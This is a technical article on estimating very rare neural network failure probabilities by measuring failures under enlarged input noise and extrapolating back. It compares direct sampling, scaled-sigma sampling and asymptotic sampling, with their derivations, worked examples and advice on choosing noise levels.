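# Estimating rare neural network failures by extrapolating from larger input noise

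## The failure probability and the limits of counting failures

Extrapolation from larger input noise is a method for estimating how often a trained neural network fails when its failures are too rare to count. Every sensor adds some random error to its measurements, which sometimes causes a network that reads the sensor to give a wrong answer. An analyst measures the failure rate at noise levels higher than those expected in use, fits a curve to the results and extends it to the realistic noise level. The method comes from structural engineering and circuit design, where failure means a collapse or a faulty circuit.

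### One image and one kind of noise

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly. We then add to every pixel value an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀, and run the classifier on the result. If it gives the wrong label, the network has failed on that draw. Noise of this strength is called nominal noise, and σ₀ should match the noise that the system will meet in use. The failure probability, P(1), is the chance that the network fails on a single new draw of nominal noise, where the 1 means one times the nominal strength. The photograph and the trained weights stay the same, so all the randomness comes from the noise, as in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020).

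Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, put the task in a general form. It needs a network, a probability distribution p(x) over inputs, and a score g(x) that is zero or more exactly when the network fails. For a classifier, the score can be the largest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right class. The failure probability is then

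P = ∫ 1[g(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this is special to images. Webb and colleagues also treat a network that gives steering advice to an unmanned aircraft, for which a failure is advice that leads to a collision.

### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Most research on the robustness of neural networks concerns whether any perturbation within a given radius of the input makes the network fail, rather than how likely random noise is to do so. A perturbation found by searching for such a failure is called an adversarial perturbation. One can easily exist for an image on which random noise almost never causes a failure.

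Webb and colleagues argue that once a single counterexample exists, the yes-or-no answer gives no information about how robust the network is, and that where none exists, proving so takes too much computation for networks of the size that many applications use. The worst case is still the right thing to study when there is an attacker, who picks the perturbation and has no reason to draw it at random. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) makes a similar distinction, treating worst-case robustness as evidence about security and failure probabilities as evidence about safety and reliability.

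The gap between the two measures can be very wide. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinarily trained network labelled 0.0% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, but kept the right label 96.16% of the time under Gaussian noise at a setting of 0.03. (The noise figure counts only images that the network gets right without noise, but this does not explain the gap.) Training the same architecture on adversarial perturbations raised the two figures to 46.34% and 99.48%. The measures can therefore improve together, but neither can be calculated from the other. The failure rates under noise, 3.84% and 0.52%, are easy to measure by brute force, which only becomes difficult at rates several orders of magnitude lower.

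Those percentages are averages over a test set, while P(1) is defined for one image. Under uniform noise at the same setting, the ordinarily trained network failed 2.36% of the time on average. But few images had a rate near that average. Zhang and colleagues report that about 90% of the images had a failure rate of 1% or less, and about 5% had a rate above 10%. Below, a failure probability is that of one input unless it is described as an average. Combining many inputs raises other problems, which are discussed with the application to trained networks.

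### What direct sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate P(1) is direct sampling, also called crude Monte Carlo: draw N independent samples of nominal noise, count the k failures, and report k/N. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is P(1 − P)/N, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets out for simulated systems in general. Dividing the standard deviation by P gives the relative standard error,

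√((1 − P)/(NP)) ≈ 1/√(NP) when P is small.

The product NP is the expected number of failures, so precision depends only on how many failures turn up. A hundred failures give a standard error of about 10%, and ten thousand give 1%. Unlike any extrapolation, the formula holds for any network and noise distribution and assumes nothing about which perturbations cause the failures.

Now suppose that P(1) is 10⁻⁶. The expected number of failures reaches a hundred after 100/10⁻⁶ = 10⁸ samples, each a full run of the network, and a failure probability ten times smaller requires ten times as many. The same arithmetic gives the 10⁷ runs that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) quote in *SCARCE* for a probability of 10⁻⁵, and the 10⁹ evaluations that *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) quotes for 10⁻⁷.

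An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how counting becomes impractical as failures get rarer. They drew 10⁶ perturbations for each of a set of handwritten digits and took the failure counts as ground truth. The failure probability averaged about 4 × 10⁻³ over the hundred images they held out for the final comparison. An image with that rate would yield about 4,000 failures and a relative standard error of 1.6%. An image with a rate of 10⁻⁶ would yield one failure on average, too few for a reliable estimate. At their reference speed of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ seconds per sample on one processor node, drawing 10⁸ samples would take 18 hours per image, or about twenty years for 10,000 test images, even though the network was small.

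A failure probability estimated from only a few failures is very imprecise. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), a study of the stability of earth slopes, found one failure in 1,000 simulations. The estimate is 1.0 × 10⁻³, but its interval runs from 0.18 × 10⁻³ to 5.6 × 10⁻³, a factor of about thirty.

### When no failure turns up

More often, the sample contains no failures. In another structural example, with a true failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) reports 30 independent runs of direct sampling at several budgets, and most of the estimates were exactly zero.

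Observing no failures in N samples still gives an upper limit on the failure probability. If the true probability is P, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − P)ᴺ, or about e^(−NP). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for P gives ln(20)/N, which is almost exactly 3/N. Any larger probability would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/N is a 95% upper limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and advised using it when there were more than 30 patients.

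A million clean runs support the claim that P(1) is below 3 × 10⁻⁶, and three million support a bound of 10⁻⁶. This takes far fewer samples than the 10⁸ needed to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶, and it may be enough when a system only has to meet a threshold. But the bound depends only on the number of clean runs. Three million clean runs give the same bound for a network that fails once in ten million draws as for one that fails once in a trillion, so they cannot show which network fails less often or whether a change in training has made failures rarer.

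### Why such small probabilities matter

A failure probability of one in a million can still mean frequent failures if the network runs often enough. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the classifier that processes them fails on one frame in a million, with fresh noise in every frame, it makes a mistake about every nine hours. A thousand vehicles with the same camera and classifier would together make about 108 mistakes an hour.

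These 108 failures are not 108 accidents, because, as Zhao stresses, safety depends on the whole system, which may have redundant sensors, fail-safes and a human supervisor. Zhao adds that how to derive a claim about the system from a network's failure probability is still an open research problem. That probability still has to be small, because the network's contribution must fit within the system's limit on failures. Safety engineers state this limit as failures per unit of time for systems that run continuously, or as failures per demand for systems that wait for a signal, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant.

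The same multiplication applies outside vision. Wang and colleagues consider a language model with many users, one in a thousand of whom tries to make it break its safety rules and succeeds 5% to 25% of the time, which gives 50 to 250 violations per million exchanges. The randomness comes from which user appears rather than from pixel noise. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the old engineering target of 99.999% success, or one failure in 100,000, to language models, where direct sampling has the same large relative variance.

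### The geometry of a rare failure

Counting uses only whether each run succeeded or failed. A better estimate requires an assumption about where the failures lie. The failure region is the set of all perturbations that make the network fail on the given image. The boundary distance d is the length of the shortest perturbation in that region, measured in units of σ₀. Finding this perturbation is the worst-case robustness problem, so d connects worst-case robustness to robustness against random noise.

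The simplest failure region is a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Its probability is easy to work out. Measure the noise in units of σ₀. Its component along any fixed direction is then a standard normal random number, however many pixels the image has. Take the direction that runs from the clean image straight towards the boundary. The network fails exactly when the component in that direction is at least d, and so

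P(1) = Φ(−d),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For d = 5 this gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the relation in reverse to calculate the distance to the nearest failure from the failure rate. If a linear classifier fails on 1% of draws at a standard deviation of 0.1, its nearest failure lies at a distance of about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noise vector of that strength has length 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54. The nearest failure is thus more than twenty times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is, although the classifier labels 99% of noisy images correctly. A network can therefore be vulnerable to an attack and still hold up well under noise, because the short path to failure runs in one particular direction and random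 noise is spread over thousands. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved that for independent Gaussian noise, the length needed to cause failures at a set rate exceeds the worst-case distance by a factor of the order of the square root of the number of input values. Their proof covers linear classifiers and others whose boundary is roughly flat near the image.

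Trained networks do not have flat boundaries, but at moderate failure rates the half-space describes many of them well. For images from CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which a network failed 1% of the time and compared it with the distance to the nearest failure that an attack could find. Most images lay close to the half-space prediction. The network trained on adversarial perturbations deviated most, and its failures were further away than predicted. The comparison was at a failure rate of 1%, ten thousand times the rate in the example above. The half-space may be less accurate at such low rates, because a boundary that looks flat at one scale may curve at another.

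Engineers convert the failure probability P to the normal scale as the reliability index, r = Φ⁻¹(1 − P), which they usually write as β. The slope study, for instance, gives an index of 2.96 and a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻³, close to the 1.5 × 10⁻³ that the formula gives for that index.

| Failure probability | Reliability index | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.33 | 10⁴ |
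| 10⁻³ | 3.09 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 10¹¹ |

For a half-space at nominal noise, r and d are equal. For any other region they can differ, because r depends on how much of the noise lands in the region and d only on its nearest point. A thin sliver of failures at distance 5 may have a probability far below 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A region that surrounds the image on all sides at distance 5 would contain nearly every draw, since a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 units long. Small errors in the index can also correspond to large errors in the probability, so reporting 4.9 when the true index is 5.0 is a 2% error in the index but overstates the probability by 67%.

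Extrapolation relies on failures quickly becoming more common as the noise grows. Let P(s) be the failure rate when the standard deviation of the noise is multiplied by a scale factor s. For the half-space at d = 5, doubling the noise halves the distance in noise units, which raises the failure rate from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to Φ(−2.5), or 0.62%. Observing a hundred failures then takes about 16,000 samples instead of 350 million. An analyst can therefore measure P(s) with relatively few samples at several scales above 1, fit a curve and extend it down to s = 1, provided that the curve keeps its shape at noise levels where sampling has produced no failures.

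## How failure rates at different noise levels are related

Extrapolating from the measured failure rates to the rate at nominal noise requires an equation for how the rate changes with noise level. Scaled-sigma sampling, from circuit design, fits the logarithm of the failure rate, while asymptotic sampling, from structural engineering, fits the reliability index. Both equations suit a flat failure boundary but differ in how much they allow for other shapes.

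### A flat boundary

For a half-space at distance d, the failure rate at noise scale s is P(s) = Φ(−d/s). Far out in its tail, the normal distribution function is close to a simpler expression:

Φ(−z) ≈ exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)).

Setting z = d/s and taking logarithms gives

ln P(s) ≈ −ln(d√(2π)) + ln s − d²/(2s²).

This is a case of the scaled-sigma formula,

ln P(s) = a + k ln s − c/s²,

with k = 1 and c = d²/2. The c term accounts for most of the change in the failure rate. At d = 5, reducing the noise from s = 2 to s = 1 lowers the rate by a factor of about 11,800 through the c term and by a factor of only 2 through the k term. The coefficient c also has a geometric meaning, since √(2c) is the distance to the nearest failure.

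The tail approximation becomes less accurate as the noise grows. For the same half-space:

| Noise scale s | Exact failure rate | Approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.97 × 10⁻⁷ | +4% |
| 2 | 0.62% | 0.70% | +13% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 6.0% | +25% |
| 5 | 15.9% | 24.2% | +53% |

### The derivation from circuit design

Gao and Boning (2023) recount in *A Review of Bayesian Methods in Electronic Design Automation* that transistor features shrank below 100 nanometres around 2000, and small random manufacturing differences began to cause significant numbers of circuits to fail. Designers simulate these differences as random variables, often hundreds of them, to estimate how often a circuit fails. In *Fast statistical analysis of rare circuit failure events via scaled-sigma sampling*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2013) proposed simulating the circuit with larger variations and extrapolating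 the failure rate back to the original variations.

Their derivation allows a failure region of any shape. Suppose that there are M independent Gaussian variables. At noise scale s, the probability density of a perturbation x is

(2πs²)^(−M/2) exp(−|x|²/(2s²)).

Divide the failure region into small cells of volume v, with cell i centred at xᵢ. Multiplying the density at each centre by v and adding up the results gives an approximation to P(s), whose logarithm is

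ln P(s) ≈ ln v − (M/2) ln(2π) − M ln s + ln Σᵢ exp(−|xᵢ|²/(2s²)).

The last term is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which mathematicians call a soft maximum, because it is close to the largest exponent when one term of the sum far exceeds the others. The largest exponent belongs to the cell nearest the clean input and is about −d²/(2s²). Substituting it for the whole sum gives

ln P(s) ≈ a − M ln s − d²/(2s²),

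which is the scaled-sigma formula with c = d²/2 and k = −M.

For the half-space, the derivation gives the right c but the wrong exponent k. The true k is 1 in any number of dimensions, while the derivation gives −3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The error comes from keeping only the largest term of the sum. The cells must be small for the sum to approximate the integral, but then a great many of them have almost the same density as the nearest one, and the number of such cells changes with s.

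For the half-space, moving a distance t beyond the boundary multiplies the density by about exp(−dt/s²), so the cells that matter lie in a layer whose thickness is proportional to s². In each of the M − 1 directions parallel to the boundary, the density falls off over a distance proportional to s. The cells that matter therefore fill a volume proportional to s² × s^(M−1), or s^(M+1). The logarithm of their number contributes (M + 1) ln s, and adding this to −M ln s leaves ln s, so k = 1.

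### What determines the exponent

The same count gives the exponent for other failure regions. Suppose the network fails everywhere outside a ball of radius d centred on the clean image. The layer of important failures is again about s² thick, but it now surrounds the whole ball, however small the noise. Its volume is proportional to s², so k = 2 − M.

Between these cases, the nearest failures can form a curve or a surface. If they form a smooth m-dimensional set, and the boundary bends away from the sphere of radius d in every remaining direction, the exponent is 1 − m. This formula also gives the earlier results for a single nearest point (m = 0) and for the whole sphere (m = M − 1).

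Suppose a failure requires j conditions to hold at once, each with its own flat boundary, and the nearest failure is at the corner where all j boundaries meet. The density then falls off over a distance proportional to s² in j directions instead of one, so the exponent is j.

| Failure region | Nearest failures | Small-noise exponent k |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | One point | 1 |
| Outside of a round cylinder | A circle | 0 |
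| Outside of a ball | The whole sphere | 2 − M |
| Corner of j conditions | One point | j |

(The cylinder's axis passes through the clean input, and its cross-section is a two-dimensional disc.)

The exponent k describes the shape of the failure region around its nearest points, while c gives only their distance. The exponent is low when the nearest failures spread out in many directions and high when they taper to a point. It can be arbitrarily large if the spike is sharp enough. For example, in two dimensions, a failure region whose width at depth t is t² has an exponent of 4.

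The derivation sets no condition on the shape of the failure region, and the c term needs almost none. As s shrinks to zero, s² ln P(s) approaches −d²/2 for any region, provided that failures occur arbitrarily close to the nearest point and fill some volume. The k term needs a stronger assumption, because a single exponent exists only if the boundary near the closest failures has a regular shape, such as those in the table. None of the shapes in the table has the exponent −M.

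The discrepancy does not show in practice because the method fits a, k and c to the measured failure rates instead of using the derived value of k. If k were fixed at −M, the formula would predict that, for a half-space at d = 5 in 3,072 dimensions, doubling the noise makes failures about 10⁹²¹ times rarer, when they become about 21,700 times more common. Good results on circuits are therefore evidence for a curve with three adjustable coefficients, but they do not confirm the derivation.

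A fitted k is also an unreliable measure of the geometry, because the approximation's errors at large noise distort it. For the half-space at d = 5, solving for the three coefficients from the exact failure rates at s = 2, 3 and 4 gives k = 0.54 and c = 13.1, whereas the true small-noise values are 1 and 12.5. The extrapolated P(1) is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is 20% too low even though the data contain no sampling error.

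### Asymptotic sampling

Structural engineers call the nearest failure the design point, and they studied it long before they extrapolated from larger noise. The first-order reliability method searches for this point and approximates the boundary there as flat, which gives a failure probability of Φ(−d). The second-order method also corrects for curvature. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* (2023) dates the completion of the theory behind both methods to the 1980s.

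The curvature correction carries over to enlarged noise in a simple way. If the boundary has curvatures κ₁, κ₂ and so on at the nearest failure, counted as positive where it bends away from the clean input, then for small s

P(s) ≈ Φ(−d/s) × (1 + dκ₁)^(−1/2) × (1 + dκ₂)^(−1/2) × …

The extra factors do not depend on s, so moderate curvature changes a but leaves k at 1. If the boundary bends towards the input as tightly as the sphere of radius d, then dκ = −1 and the factor becomes infinite, because the nearest failures no longer form an isolated point and k is no longer 1.

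Searching for the design point can be difficult when a structure has many parts that can fail in combination. *Extrapolation Method for System Reliability Assessment* (Qin, Nishijima and Faber, 2012) reports that two proposals for avoiding this search by extrapolation appeared independently in 2009. Naess and colleagues relaxed the definition of failure, which is a form of extrapolation from the failure score, while Christian Bucher increased the noise.

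Bucher's starting point is that the reliability index of a half-space is r(s) = d/s. A single measurement at any noise level then suffices, because multiplying the measured index by s gives the index at nominal noise. For other failure regions, this proportionality holds only in the limit of small noise. Bucher therefore adds a term that vanishes in that limit:

r(s) = A/s + Bs.

Bucher (2020), in *Time-Variant Structural Reliability Analysis*, writes r(s) as β = A·f + B/f, where f = 1/s. Multiplying by s gives s·r(s) = A + Bs², so a plot of s·r(s) against s² should be a straight line. The analyst fits this line by least squares and calculates r(1) = A + B. The coefficient A estimates the boundary distance d, and B is zero when the failure region is a half-space. Bucher chose this form because it has the correct limit, though other forms would too.

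To compare it with the scaled-sigma formula, square the index and apply the tail approximation. At small s this gives

ln P(s) ≈ −ln(A√(2π)) − AB + ln s − A²/(2s²).

The exponent is therefore always 1. The coefficient B only multiplies the small-noise failure rate by a constant, e^(−AB), as curvature does. Asymptotic sampling thus assumes one nearest failure, or a few isolated ones, on a smooth boundary that is not curved too tightly towards the input. For a region with another exponent, the true index contains an additional term proportional to s ln s, which two coefficients cannot reproduce. Where the assumption holds, the method estimates one fewer coefficient than scaled-sigma sampling, and for an exact half-space its only error is sampling error.

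The early tests were on structures. In *Solution of the first passage problem by asymptotic sampling*, Bucher (2009) simulated a structure shaken by an earthquake, with 1,000 random variables describing the ground motion. Direct sampling with a million runs gave a reliability index of 3.75. Extrapolation gave 3.35 with the smallest sample size, 100, and between 3.70 and 3.80 with sample sizes of 200 to 1,000. An index of 3.35 corresponds to a failure probability more than four times the one from direct sampling, while the other estimates correspond to probabilities within about 25% of it.

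Bucher's 2020 paper also tests whether the number of variables matters. The boundary was flat, with a true index of 5, and the number of variables ranged from 10 to 100,000. For each number of variables, twenty repetitions with 1,000 samples each gave an average index between 4.94 and 5.00, with a standard deviation between 0.22 and 0.26. An error of one standard deviation in the index changes the estimated failure probability by a factor of about three in either direction. The test shows that sampling error does not grow with dimension when the boundary is flat, but it cannot show whether the curve has the right shape, because r(s) = d/s is exact for this region. Dimension can matter a great deal for curved boundaries, as the exponent 2 − M for the outside of a ball indicates.

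### Failures that require several conditions

Many engineered systems fail only when several components fail together, which produces the corners described above. Qin and colleagues designed a formula for them, in a scheme that they and Nishijima had begun to develop in 2010. In the notation used here, it is

P(s) ≈ a × Φ(−c₁/s) × Φ(−c₂/s) × … × Φ(−cⱼ/s),

with one factor for each condition that is exactly met at the nearest failure. The squares of the distances c₁ to cⱼ add up to d². (These are distances, unlike the c of the scaled-sigma formula.) With a single condition, the formula reduces to the half-space with a constant correction for curvature. With j conditions, its small-noise exponent is j.

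The derivation assumes a single nearest failure, but Qin and colleagues note that a finite number of failures at the same distance leads to the same form. If these points have different values of j, their formula implies that the ones with the smallest j dominate, because s raised to a higher power vanishes faster as s shrinks. Qin and colleagues instead write that the ones with the largest j dominate.

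The analyst also has to supply j, which is usually unknown. Qin and colleagues recommend the largest value the problem allows and expect the fit to push any unnecessary distances towards zero. In their example of six wires that share a load, the fit returned one distance of 4.97 and five that were practically zero, because the failure of one wire usually overloads the rest.

For larger noise, they multiply the formula by a further factor,

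(1 − exp(−b₁ − b₂/s²)) / (1 − exp(−b₃ − b₄/s²)),

which approaches 1 as s shrinks. It rests on a rough argument about how quickly the failure region widens with distance from the clean input. Even with a single condition, the complete formula has six coefficients. Qin and colleagues themselves warn that a curve with enough coefficients can match any set of measurements and still be wrong outside their range.

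They compared the schemes on regions with known failure probabilities, fitting each curve to failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². With a million samples at each noise level, sampling error was negligible, so the differences between the schemes come almost entirely from their equations.

| Failure region | Exponent k | True P(1) | Asymptotic sampling ÷ truth | Qin and colleagues ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
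| Outside of a circle | 0 | 3.73 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Either of two conditions | 1 | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Corner of two conditions | 2 | 4.14 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Corner of three conditions | 3 | 2.46 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The error of asymptotic sampling grows as the exponent rises above 1, and for the three-condition corner the estimate is only one-fiftieth of the true value. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that Bucher proposed the method only for single components. Their own scheme's perfect scores on the corners are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a corner's true failure probability is exactly a product of normal distribution functions. The circle is a harder test because it has infinitely many nearest failures and the derivation does not cover it.

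Leaving the exponent free also improves the estimate for the three-condition corner. If the scaled-sigma formula passes through the corner's exact failure rates of 10⁻², 10⁻²·⁵ and 10⁻³, it predicts a P(1) of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, which is half the true value. Asymptotic sampling predicts a fiftieth of the true value.

Research on these formulas has continued in both fields. Sun, Li and colleagues added a confidence interval to the circuit method in *Fast Statistical Analysis of Rare Circuit Failure Events via Scaled-Sigma Sampling* (2015). Rashki, Faes and colleagues combined extrapolation with subset simulation, which estimates a rare probability as a product of larger ones, in *Asymptotic subset simulation* (2025). They caution that when failures occur in isolated regions, increasing the noise may not raise the failure rate.

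### Small noise in the theory, large noise in the data

All the derivations above describe what happens as s approaches zero, but the measurements have to come from large s, where failures are common enough to count. How much this mismatch matters depends on the failure region.

Qin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two dimensions, using a parabola as the boundary. Its nearest point is at distance 1 from the origin, and the theory gives a curvature factor of 0.577. They fitted the simple version of their formula, a × Φ(−c₁/s), at five noise levels between s = 0.29 and s = 0.32, where the failure rates are a few in ten thousand. The fit gave a curvature factor of a = 0.53 and a distance of c₁ = 0.9965, both close to the theory, and the fitted curve followed the true failure rates down to s = 0.2.

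They then fitted the same formula between s = 1 and s = 1.67, where roughly one draw in ten fails, and obtained a = 0.36 and a distance of 0.81. At s = 0.2, this fit gives a failure rate of about 9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the accurate fit. Both fits used the same boundary and formula, so the choice of noise levels alone made the estimate more than fifty times too high.

Even a failure rate of one in ten thousand can be too high for the theory to apply. In a three-condition corner with each boundary at distance 1, Qin and colleagues found that s·r(s) levels off only when s is below about 0.25. At s = 0.25, the failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is far too low to measure by counting failures and lower than most applications would require.

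In high dimensions, the theory can be inaccurate at nominal noise as well. For a half-space, the relative error of the tail approximation is about s²/d² in any number of dimensions. For the outside of a ball, the first correction to the small-noise formula is about (M − 2)s²/d², so the formula is accurate only when typical noise vectors are much shorter than the radius. Suppose a network fails on a CIFAR-10 image whenever the perturbation is longer than 60. Nominal noise vectors are typically about 55 long, and P(1) is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. Even though failures are this rare, the small-noise formula is too low by a factor of more than six. At s = 1.1, nearly nine draws in ten fail, and the formula is too low by a factor of nearly 200.

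An analyst who knew the shape of the failure region could calculate how small s must be for the formula to hold. Without that knowledge, Qin and colleagues concede, an analyst cannot tell in advance whether the noise levels in an experiment are small enough.

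## Choosing noise levels, fitting the curve and computing an interval

An analyst who does not know the shape of the failure region has to choose the noise levels largely by trial. The choice matters because extrapolation amplifies sampling error, so a 10% error in one measured failure rate can change the estimate of P(1) by a factor of more than two. The amplification depends on the noise levels, the number of samples at each and the number of coefficients in the curve.

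### The procedure

With the scaled-sigma formula, ln P(s) = a + k ln s − c/s², the analyst takes five steps.

1. Choose at least three scale factors s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, all above 1, because the formula has three coefficients.
2. At each scale factor sᵢ, draw nᵢ noise vectors with standard deviation sᵢσ₀ in every coordinate, add each one to the clean input, run the network and count the failures. The measured rate P̂ᵢ is the number of failures divided by nᵢ.
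3. Fit the coefficients by weighted least squares, which means finding the a, k and c that minimise Σᵢ ωᵢ (ln P̂ᵢ − a − k ln sᵢ + c/sᵢ²)², with weights ωᵢ = nᵢP̂ᵢ/(1 − P̂ᵢ).
4. Set s = 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the estimate is P̂(1) = exp(a − c).
5. Resample the measured rates. For each level, draw a new failure count from a binomial distribution with nᵢ trials and failure probability P̂ᵢ, then repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new counts. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form a 95% interval.

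The relative standard error of a measured rate, √((1 − P)/(nP)), is also the approximate standard error of its logarithm. The weight ωᵢ is one over the square of this error, so a level with a thousand failures gets roughly ten times the weight of a level with a hundred. If there are exactly three levels, the curve passes through all three measured rates, so the weights make no difference.

Asymptotic sampling follows the same steps but fits a different curve. The analyst converts each rate to a reliability index, r̂ = Φ⁻¹(1 − P̂), and fits s·r(s) = A + Bs². The standard error of r̂ is √(P(1 − P)/n)/φ(r), where φ is the standard normal density, and the standard error of s·r̂ is s times that.

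A noise level with no failures can't be included when fitting a curve to the logarithm of the failure rate, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. At a level with only a few failures, the error in that logarithm is far from normally distributed. A maximum likelihood fit to the failure counts can include levels with no failures, but a few failures still provide little information.

Step 5 accounts only for sampling error. Every repetition uses the same formula, so if the formula has the wrong shape, all the repetitions share the resulting error and the interval does not widen.

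### A flat boundary at distance 5

The half-space at d = 5 has a true P(1) of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Its exact failure rates at s = 2, 3 and 4 are 0.0062, 0.0478 and 0.1056. With three levels, fitting the scaled-sigma formula means solving three equations for three unknowns, and the prediction at s = 1 is a weighted sum of the measured logarithms:

ln P̂(1) = 9.99 ln P̂(2) − 19.26 ln P̂(3) + 10.27 ln P̂(4).

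These multipliers depend only on the choice of levels. They must add up to 1, and the weighted sums they give for ln s and 1/s² must equal 0 and 1, the values of those terms at nominal noise. These three conditions determine the three multipliers uniquely. With the exact rates, the sum gives P̂(1) = 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, the 20% underestimate caused by the formula's inaccuracy at large noise.

On the ordinary scale the multipliers become powers. A measured rate at s = 2 that is 10% too high raises the estimate by a factor of 1.1 to the power 9.99, or 2.6. A rate at s = 3 that is only 5% too high lowers it by the same factor. Errors of this size are normal with 10,000 samples per level:

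| Scale factor s | Expected failures | Relative standard error | Multiplier | Error passed on to ln P̂(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 | 12.7% | 9.99 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 478 | 4.5% | −19.26 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1,056 | 2.9% | 10.27 | 0.30 |

The levels are independent, so the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the last column, which is 1.56. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 3.05, which corresponds to a factor of 21 in either direction. A typical 95% interval for the failure probability would run from about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. Its upper end is more than 400 times its lower end, even though each measurement is quite precise.

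Even so, the samples are more useful at the larger noise levels than at nominal noise. Drawing all 30,000 at s = 1 would almost certainly produce no failures, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 10⁻⁴. The upper end of the extrapolated interval is about twenty times lower, although, unlike the rule-of-three limit, it depends on the extrapolation formula.

Narrowing the interval to a factor of 2 each way would take about 194,000 samples per level, or 580,000 in all. Direct sampling needs about eight failures for similar precision, which at this failure rate means 28 million samples. Direct sampling therefore needs nearly fifty times as many samples as extrapolation for this half-space, but taking more samples would not remove extrapolation's 20% underestimate.

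### Levels too close to nominal, and levels too far away

Moving the levels towards s = 1 shortens the extrapolation and makes the small-noise formula more accurate, but failures become scarce. Moving them away produces plenty of failures and lengthens the extrapolation. The half-space at d = 5 shows both effects, again with 10,000 samples at each level:

| Scale factors | Failures expected at the lowest level | Multipliers | Estimate from exact rates ÷ truth | 95% sampling error, factor each way |
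|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 2, 3 | 4 | 5.3, −6.4, 2.1 | 0.95 | about 200 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 62 | 10.0, −19.3, 10.3 | 0.80 | 21 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 478 | 40.7, −85.9, 46.2 | 0.52 | about 600 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 62 | 6, −9, 4 | 0.61 | 5 |

With levels at 1.5, 2 and 3, the multipliers are small and the formula is accurate to 5%, but the lowest level is expected to produce only four failures, which makes the estimate too imprecise to be useful. The factor of 200 is rough, because the normal approximation is poor for so few failures, and about one run in seventy would produce none at that level. With levels at 3, 4 and 5, every rate is precise to within 5%, but the multipliers are so large that the interval is even wider.

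The error depends on the spacing of the noise levels as well as their distance from s = 1. The levels 2, 4 and 8 have the same lowest level as 2, 3 and 4, but they reduce the sampling error from a factor of 21 to a factor of 5 because widely separated points determine the bend in the curve much better. They also increase the underestimate from 20% to 39%. This trade-off is worthwhile for a half-space, but it can be a bad one for other failure regions, since the failures found at eight times the nominal noise may be very different from those that matter at s = 1.

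The analyst also has to divide the samples among the levels. The sampling error is smallest when the number of samples at each level is proportional to the absolute value of its multiplier times √((1 − P)/P). With 30,000 samples, this rule puts about 15,700 at s = 2, 10,600 at s = 3 and 3,700 at s = 4. This reduces the error from a factor of 21 to a factor of 15.5, a much smaller improvement than a better choice of levels gives.

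Gasser (2018) tested asymptotic sampling in *Contributions to reliability assessment of engineering structures* and found that accuracy depends mainly on the level closest to nominal. Gasser proposed making the number of samples at each level proportional to 1/s. In the half-space example, this rule gives a factor of 17, which is most of the possible gain, without needing to know the failure rates. Gasser also suggests about 1,000 samples at the lowest level, which is enough only if the failure rate there is fairly high. For the half-space at d = 5, 1,000 samples at s = 2 would produce about six failures.

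### Rules for choosing the levels

The right noise levels depend on the failure probability, which is unknown, so one option is to search for them. Bayrak's (2023) doctoral thesis on asymptotic sampling, *Mekanik sistemlerin güvenilirlik tahmini için yeni bir güvenilirlik ekstrapolasyon yöntemi geliştirilmesi*, describes the rule that Bucher used in the original version of the method. The rule starts at nominal noise and repeatedly multiplies 1/s by 0.9 until a sample contains at least ten failures. For the half-space at d = 5, with 10,000 samples per attempt, the expected number of failures first exceeds ten at s = 1.69, after five increases in the noise.

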